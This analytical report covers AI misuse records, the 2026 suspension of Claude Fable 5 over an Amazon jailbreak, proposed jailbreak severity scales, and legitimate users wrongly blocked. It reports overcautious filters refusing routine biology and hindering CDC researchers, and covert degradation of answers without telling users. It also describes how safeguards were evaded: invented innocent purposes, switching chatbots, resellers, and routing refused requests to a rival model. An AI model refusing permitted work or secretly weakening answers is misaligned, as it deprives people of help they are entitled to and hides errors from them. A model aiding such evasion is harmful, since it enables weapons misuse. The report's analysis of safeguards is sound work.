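The coverage doesn't make clear how much of this involved jailbreaks. The Decoder's summary describes users asking for instructions and getting them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, says that users can bypass the refusal rules, but not how many did. If some users simply asked, without a jailbreak, their cases are ordinary false negatives, which a test of jailbreak resistance alone would miss.

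The employees commented on how easy the guides were to follow, which doesn't establish that following one would work. Most of the undergraduates in the laboratory trial failed at standard procedures, even with a fully equipped laboratory and a choice of models. But a poison may require far fewer practical steps than a virus, so the trial is less reassuring about poisons.

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI at first classed GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts of the users concerned but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

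### Five cases involving scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of possible misuse of the company's platform for biological weapons. Anthropic says it is the first private firm to publish evidence of such possible misuse of its own platform. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm.

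| Research | Help from Claude | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Editing of research write-ups | Blocked an earlier grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | A full grant application in about an hour | Allowed it |
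| A catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Work on both | Largely allowed it |
| Redesign of toxins on a computer | Research work and progress reports | Largely allowed it |

None of the five cases depended on a jailbreak in the usual sense. The main restriction the scientists evaded was Anthropic's ban on customers in certain regions. They used resellers, disguised connections and newly made accounts. Some also obscured the purpose of their research. In the toxin case, the user told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague.

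A refusal may matter little to somebody with other options, as the chikungunya case shows. The classifiers blocked the grant application, which came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists and proposed changes that could make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer then built a feature that sent requests to a rival company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the feature's code because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

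In the bird flu case, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models seem to have limited the damage. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two less capable models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The estimate is the company's own, but it fits the limited abilities of those models.

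Strong models helped in the smallpox-family case because the application involved weakening a virus, which the classifiers permit. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system. The classifiers let the toxin and venom projects through by design. Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction, and these users were specialists working on new compounds with possible medical uses. Classifiers strict enough to catch these projects would also have blocked drug research.

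The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates the cases. Anthropic closed the accounts, but its classifiers completely blocked only the requests linked to the chikungunya grant. According to the article, the company withheld names partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims.

Anthropic chose these cases as notable examples and says they are not typical. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It sees the cases as evidence that such institutions want to use its models for dual-use work, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It also says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it no longer gives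 that assurance for its newest models.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Jailbreaks feature more clearly in a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they used. One former fighter explained the appeal by saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

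ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes how the group's factions set up teams of 5 to 20 people who questioned chatbots and passed the answers to fighters. The teams asked about bomb-making, captured weapons, tactics and supplies. From about 2023, the Islamic State gave one faction training, laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting round the platforms' restrictions.

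Much of this needed no jailbreak, because questions about repairing vehicles or moving supplies look harmless. Chatbots did refuse questions about explosives, but a former commander called the restrictions manageable and said that users got past them by inventing an innocent purpose. If one chatbot still refused, they tried another. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

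The interviews are the most direct evidence in these records that an armed group obtained help through jailbreaks and used it. But they are recollections of former members, and nobody could check them against the chat logs. The interviewees credited AI with better bombs and with attacks that needed fewer fighters. The Islamic State was also training them during the same period, and without a comparison group, the effect of the chatbots can't be separated from the effect of that training.

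The evidence is also old for this subject. Accounts conflict on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner puts most in 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, and ASIS International says the AI use they described was mainly from that year. The later interview dates are compatible with this, since interviewees could have been describing earlier use.

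AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then. This is true of the best protections against biological misuse, but the strictest filters have not mainly targeted conventional explosives. ASIS International cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of requests drawn from real terrorism cases. The GAO's success with an explosives scenario in spring 2026 also suggests that a persistent user could still get this kind of help from some leading chatbots.

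### What misuse records leave out

A company can only record the misuse that it notices. If it finds 300 dangerous users, the true number could be about 333 or 3,000, depending on whether its checks catch 90% of them or 10%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which catch rate is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either.

The people who appear in misuse records are probably not typical of those who misuse models. Someone who states a murderous aim or repeatedly triggers a filter is easy to find, but a jailbreak that works on the first attempt, with a question that looks like ordinary chemistry, is much harder to notice. Anthropic similarly treats openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. These records may therefore overstate how often safeguards stop dangerous people.

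A count of cases also can't be turned into a rate without the total traffic. Hundreds of ChatGPT users are a tiny share of all its users, but they should be compared with everyone who asked about the same subjects, most of whom presumably had a legitimate reason. The published accounts don't include that total, so they can't be used to estimate how many legitimate users a stricter filter would have refused.

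The biological records do not include outcomes. None of the published cases ends with a weapon. The answers may not have been good enough, the users may never have meant to act, or they may have given up at a later step.

Cybercrime leaves more visible results. In the same September report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used Claude to break into companies. In one attack, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting sign-in data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These criminals clearly got practical help, but Anthropic bases its judgement that AI made them faster on its knowledge of earlier attacks, since nobody can observe the same criminals working without AI.

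Company records don't include attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could report its biological cases partly because it operates the system its models run on. If stronger safeguards pushed attackers from hosted chatbots to open-weight models, the number of recorded cases would fall even if the danger did not.

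## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

Uplift trials and misuse records take months to produce, but a newly found jailbreak may need a response within hours. In June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers about a bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to a government order that took the model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and no agreed measure existed to settle it. Anthropic and then the Frontier Model Forum have since proposed scales for grading jailbreaks.

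### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers that send requests in sensitive areas to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users, so a sufficiently powerful jailbreak could make them available to anyone.

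Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak shortly after the release. Anthropic disputed it, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which counts any bypass of a safeguard. Anthropic said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of a jailbreak that met its definition.

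Amazon's findings had a much larger effect. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which relays reporting by Fortune and Politico, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials on Thursday, 11 June. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. The government had reportedly asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may have been responding to that request. Amazon's commercial interests conflict, because it sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also makes competing models.

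On Friday evening, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, over 100 in total according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic and the Commerce Department had agreed, according to CyberScoop, to deploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

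### What the bypass yielded

According to Anthropic, Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos and had involved only routine defensive work.

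This argument about uplift is strong for the specific answers Amazon obtained, because an attacker who could have had them from a freely downloadable model gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because a task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show whether the same prompting would make Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic says the prompting would not do this, but the only test Anthropic describes is the comparison with other models.

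The demonstration code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's July categories treat finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk dual use, but they treat writing exploits as high-risk, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The classifiers therefore seem to have let through at least one answer of a kind they were supposed to block. Amazon's researchers could be right that they bypassed the safeguard even if Anthropic is right that the bypass was of little use to an attacker.

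The administration cited national security. Fortune reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models to get past the guardrails against malicious use. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. Anthropic's published timeline does not mention a refusal.

The officials had some grounds for acting quickly. They knew from Anthropic's publicity how capable the underlying model was, and the company didn't publish its comparison with weaker models until the controls ended. If the technique had been universal, anyone else who discovered it could have used it for as long as the officials waited. The order still suited the danger poorly. A rule based on nationality doesn't stop American attackers, and it shuts out foreign defenders. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose trusted users already had most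 of what a jailbreak of Fable 5 could offer.

Outside commentators have mostly sided with Anthropic on how severe the bypass was, though on little evidence. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and calls the government's response outsized, but admits to knowing very little about the specifics. It also attributes some of the alarm to a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that early users of Mythos regarded it as a cyberweapon. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

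In July, FAR.AI ran a more independent check, testing how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. The result supports Anthropic's claim that nobody had broadly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but FAR.AI probably tested the repaired model, and the result doesn't show whether Amazon's narrower technique was dangerous.

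### How a safety margin absorbs a bypass

Anthropic's defence also rests on a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin includes tasks such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding vulnerabilities that ordinary tools already detect. Anthropic regards such work as mostly defensive and would prefer to allow it, but still blocks a large fraction of these requests.

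A simple model shows why this can make a successful jailbreak harmless. Give each request a danger level x from 0 to 1, and suppose that the classifier normally scores it correctly and blocks everything above a threshold T. A jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score by d. The request then gets through if

x − d ≤ T, or equivalently x ≤ T + d

If requests become truly harmful at level H, the jailbreak yields nothing harmful as long as

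d < H − T

The right-hand side is the width of the safety margin. The table uses invented numbers, with truly harmful requests starting at 0.8.

| Threshold | Width of margin | Highest danger level answered when a jailbreak lowers scores by 0.2 | The same, when it lowers them by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 (harmful) | 1.0 (everything gets through) |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 (not harmful) | 0.9 (harmful) |

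Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches into the classifiers' wide margin, or sometimes into ambiguous requests, but not into the core behaviours the classifiers exist to block. Narrow harmful jailbreaks reach those core behaviours, but Anthropic usually rates their severity as low to moderate because they let an attacker do only one dangerous thing. Universal jailbreaks concern Anthropic most. It classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

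If a request is disguised well enough to score near zero on the classifier, no tolerable margin will catch it. The margin also harms legitimate users even when nobody attacks, because they send nearly all the requests that fall inside it. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how harmful missed misuse is compared with wrongful refusals, as in the rule for setting a filter's threshold.

A wide margin also helps explain the June dispute. The more harmless requests a filter blocks, the more ways there are to bypass it without getting anything harmful, and each of these bypasses counts as a jailbreak under the usual definition. A cautious developer may therefore have more reported jailbreaks than a careless one, and a government that counts them without grading them would penalize the developer for being cautious.

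### The repair and its cost

Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A 1% success rate would still give an attacker about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer in 50 independent tries, so the claim that these answers lack useful detail matters as much as the 99% figure. That figure also covers only Amazon's technique, so it is weak evidence about variants that an attacker might derive from it.

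When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Somebody who repeats Amazon's experiment might therefore still receive much the same list, unless safeguards on Opus 4.8 prevent this. The benefit of the repair is that it keeps people from using the technique to access capabilities of Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 lacks.

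Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and it promised to keep refining the filter. The Decoder notes that users had already complained about restrictions in the first release. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the misuse prevented. If the blocked technique really gave attackers nothing new, almost any increase in false positives was not worth it on security grounds, although it may have been necessary to get the controls lifted.

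### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a shared standard for scoring the severity of software flaws, which helps organisations decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any class of security problem that nobody can fully solve needs such a standard, and that the industry spent two decades learning this about software vulnerabilities.

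In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. It grades a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
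- Breadth is the number of distinct targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score.

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns expertise in computer security, while ease of weaponization, the third, concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can operate may still produce output that would impress a professional hacker. Capability gain also falls if the output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the security expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

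The assessor adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 (5³) times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so a technique that is ten times as useful to an attacker and ten times as easy to obtain is a hundred times as serious.

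An assessor can raise the calculated level, but nobody can lower it. Reasons to raise it include, for instance, that the model has revealed a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, that no quick fix exists, or that the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another known one. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

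If capability gain is zero, though, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a vast number of Java programs use, which became public in December 2021. In the first two versions of the example, a hypothetical jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in that month, when no other tool can. The jailbreak gives an attacker something new, so its capability gain is above zero. In the third version, the model does essentially the same thing today, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero and the level is CJS-0, even if the technique is public, easy to use and effective on other targets of the same kind.

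By the same reasoning, if weaker models could produce everything in the Amazon report, as Anthropic found, the bypass added no capability and would rate CJS-0. If the scale had been in force in June and the government had accepted Anthropic's tests, the scale would have supported recording the bypass rather than suspending the model. That outcome is defensible on the evidence Anthropic has published, but it also favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale within weeks of losing its main product over this incident.

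### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's framework. The table compares the two documents.

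| | Anthropic's draft (July) | Forum's version 1.0 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness to an attacker** | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| **Ease of finding and using the technique** | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| **Top score for capability gain** | 4, for expert-level output or a significant speed-up for experts | 3, for abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
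| **Final rating** | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| **Adjustment** | The assessor may raise the level but not lower it | Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |

The Forum scores every axis from 0 to 3 and describes the ends of each. A jailbreak scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores 0 for ease of deployment if a highly skilled person has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort. It scores 0 for ease of discovery if an attacker needs a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure to find the jailbreak.

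The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the other two as likelihood, then combines them. Simply adding the scores would give two very different jailbreaks the same total of 7. One, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1, would give a few skilled people almost the full power of an unguarded model. The other, with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 3, would be a well-known trick that adds little to existing tools. The Forum's rule that capability gain limits the other scores should help to separate such cases, since it prevents a trivial jailbreak from scoring high on publicity alone.

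The Forum says that a problem with a score of zero should still go through the platform's usual policies and standard security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Neither version has a separate axis for what the model is connected to. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automatic actions, and not on the technique alone. A jailbreak that may produce nothing worse than a bad answer from a text-only chatbot could do much more damage in an agent with access to a company's customer records. Developers can use a score for the technique to decide which weakness to repair first, but a business that uses the model also has to consider what it has allowed the model to do.

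### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain can override every other factor, so the rating depends heavily on which existing tools the assessor counts. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that the industry might benefit from shared practices. Both scales now use a moving baseline, so assessors can disagree about which tools count as available. A public scanner clearly does, but an expensive commercial model is available only to some attackers, and a rival's model might produce the same output only if someone jailbreaks it too.

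Suppose that one jailbreak makes ten leading models equally dangerous. If each developer counts the other nine jailbroken models as existing tools, all ten will record a capability gain of zero. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scoring method, instead gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on more models and more companies' products, because it has a larger "blast radius". A government that wants to know how much danger the jailbreak creates overall would do better with 0DIN's approach than with a baseline that includes jailbroken rivals. A developer could report both scores and list the tools it used for comparison, so that others could repeat the test.

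### Developers as their own graders

A developer that finds a serious jailbreak in its own product may have to withdraw the product at great expense, so it has good reason to want a low score. The rule in Anthropic's draft against lowering a level offers limited protection because it applies only after somebody has scored the four axes. An assessor who wants a low result can choose a generous baseline and end the process at capability gain.

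Outside researchers have faced this problem with no scale for grading jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he says that developers listen to his team's reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A researcher without Gleave's contacts would presumably find it harder to get a response.

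Published criteria would at least narrow such disputes to particular scores. An outsider can check whether a weaker model finds the same flaw, as long as the developer releases enough detail. The top of the Forum's capability axis is harder to verify, because it refers to the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer can run. In Anthropic's draft, a technique can score 0 on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A researcher who keeps her finding confidential therefore lowers its rating, and perhaps its priority, even though someone less responsible might soon discover it too.

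Government testers could grade the most serious cases. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the resulting safeguards with them for independent testing, and give designated agencies early access to powerful new models. It also wants the government to set common rules in law for every leading developer. An assessor at CAISI would have no product to protect, but the events of June suggest that governments face their own pressures and tend to react before tests are complete. A joint assessment, with the evidence open to both Anthropic and the government, would have addressed most of what they argued about that month.

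### From cyberattacks to biology

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, and several of their assumptions fail for biological weapons. In computer security, an assessor can give the same code to a weaker model and see within minutes whether it finds the flaw. No comparably quick and safe test can show whether an answer would help somebody make a pathogen. Even the eight-week laboratory trial was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate reliably. Experts would have to score capability gain by judging written answers, which is a much weaker basis for a score that can override all the others.

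The axis also ranks attackers in the wrong order for biology. Anthropic's draft gives its top score to jailbreaks that accelerate experts and treats help that benefits only novices as less serious, but the company's biological safeguards exist mainly to stop novices. A biological version would have to give a high score to an answer that lets a beginner complete a step she could not otherwise manage, even if it teaches a specialist nothing.

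The Log4Shell example applies least well to biology. When every scanner can find a software flaw, defenders can find it too and most can patch it, so a lower score partly reflects a real fall in danger. Human vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed in the same way. If several open-weight models could explain how to make a pathogen, a rating based on the moving baseline would fall to zero just when the threat was greatest. A biological scale could therefore also show the result against Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline.

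Breadth is the easiest axis to apply to biological jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's draft, a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack, and a biological weapon requires a great many steps. Discoverability would also apply, but the rating would be hard to check. A security researcher can often publish a flaw once the developer has fixed it, which lets others judge whether the score was fair. Publishing the answers from a biological jailbreak could spread dangerous knowledge, so very few people outside the company and the government would see the evidence.

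## Legitimate users turned away, and verified access

Fable 5's filters had been blocking legitimate users since the day the model came out, and these early errors are better documented than the ones the June repair added.

Much of the blocking was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Building a narrower filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and Anthropic preferred to give people in other fields the model sooner, though it knew the blocking would frustrate biologists. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that basic questions about cancer made the system switch to a weaker model, and quotes a spokesperson who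 called overly conservative safeguards necessary.

Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A filter that interrupted every session about biology would stay below 5% if biology came up in one session in 25. The estimate is far above the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's research classifiers flagged in traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because a session contains many requests, but also because Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity and much more of biology.

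### Complaints and one count

Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched him to the weaker Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". If greetings alone set off the filter, it would have triggered in far more than 5% of sessions. Something else the tool sent from his account may have been the cause, although he said no files were involved.

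Claburn also describes an immunologist, Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, and a customer who couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system rerouted his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected screenshots that users posted after Fable 5 returned in July, showing flagged questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

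These reports are good evidence that the errors happened, especially where a named specialist described his own work. They can't show how common the errors were, since people rarely post screenshots of questions the model answered normally.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, tried Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%.

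| Exam subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The pattern fits Anthropic's account that it had blocked nearly the whole subject. The 36% means little outside the test, because it depends on how many of the questions concerned biology and medicine.

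The test's headline finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, could be due to chance. With 15 questions in each group, chance alone would produce a difference this large in either direction about one time in ten. The safer conclusion is that the filter didn't distinguish schoolwork from virology. The zero block rate for computer security doesn't contradict Lee's experience, because the exam questions covered concepts and he was doing practical work.

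### The disease-control researchers

In the most serious reported case, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends reported this, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation. Rodents carry hantaviruses, which can cause fatal illness in people.

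A claim from a newspaper investigation deserves more weight than a screenshot, but the Digital Trends account is only one sentence long and doesn't identify the Claude model, the number of requests it blocked or the length of any delay. It is a credible report that safeguards obstructed public-health work, but it is not evidence that the outbreak lasted longer or that a patient came to harm.

The case also shows that the rule for setting a filter's threshold oversimplifies by treating every wrongful refusal as equally harmful. A student who can't get an answer about mitochondria can open a textbook, but a disease-control agency may lose hours that matter during an outbreak. The facts the agency needs about a pathogen are also close to those a filter is meant to withhold. Exempting the agency would solve this, but only if the exemption were arranged before the outbreak.

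### What a blocked user receives

A system that flags a request can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model, or deliberately answer it badly without telling the user, and Fable 5 has done all three.

In the test with exam questions, Claude Code refused a question about giraffes and returned an error message saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. A person can ignore the error, but an automated job may stop altogether if one of its steps returns one. A student who asks such a question is also accused of breaking the rules.

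Flagged requests usually fell back to a weaker model. The notice quoted by NDTV Profit is milder than the error message, since it says that the safeguards are intentionally broad and may flag safe, routine work. Users lose almost nothing on easy questions, because the weaker model can answer them too, but they lose more as tasks get harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but still scored a record 53%. Its ranking dropped significantly in evaluations that counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately.

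Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much fallback lowers performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. Most of the five-point gap is probably due to tasks that the safeguards handed to Opus 4.8, even though the test consists of ordinary programming work and nobody designed it to look dangerous.

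With a better fallback model, legitimate users lose less when their questions are flagged. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology questions to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. This also gives attackers better answers, so fallback is safe only as long as the second model, with its own safeguards, can't provide the help that the first one withholds.

Scientists also have difficulty when the system switches models partway through a project, because the finished analysis then combines work from two models of different ability. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, advises researchers to record the exact model used and every switch to a fallback model, and to repeat important analyses.

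They could not have followed that advice for the third response. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the controversy to page 13 of Fable 5's system card, the developer's report on the model's safety tests. If a request seemed to concern the development of frontier language models, Anthropic planned to weaken the answer without telling the user. According to Claburn, the methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

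Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 were meant to avoid speeding up competitors that break its terms, rather than to stop weapons or cyberattacks. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Anthropic told Goldman that it had made the wrong trade-off, apologised, and said it would make these safeguards visible, though users might see more false positives while it refined them. The changelog of Anthropic's revised system card confirms that these safeguards no longer differ in kind from the model's others.

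Secretly weakening answers may hinder attackers more than refusing openly, but it makes false positives much more harmful. Attackers who see a refusal know to try something else, and in experiments by Sun and colleagues, those who could see which requests passed did far better than those with a fixed plan. A novice might also waste months on a deliberately bad answer. But a doctor may act on a secretly weakened answer, when an open refusal would have let her look elsewhere. Users also can't report errors they can't see, so the developer loses its main source of information about whom the filter is hurting. Anthropic estimated that few people would be affected, but a user couldn't tell from that estimate whether she was one of them.

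### A better classifier or a looser rule

Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, Anthropic produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

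People should now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development. If the original filter caught nearly every biology question and the mix of questions stayed the same, the new filter would still catch roughly one in seven.

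Anthropic later described the 85% differently. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, it said that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures would match only if almost every earlier fallback had concerned such requests. For example, if 10 of every 100 earlier fallbacks had concerned professional research and the filter still caught all 10, an 85% overall fall would leave 15 fallbacks, 5 of them on elementary requests. Fallbacks on elementary requests would then have fallen from 90 to 5, or by 94%.

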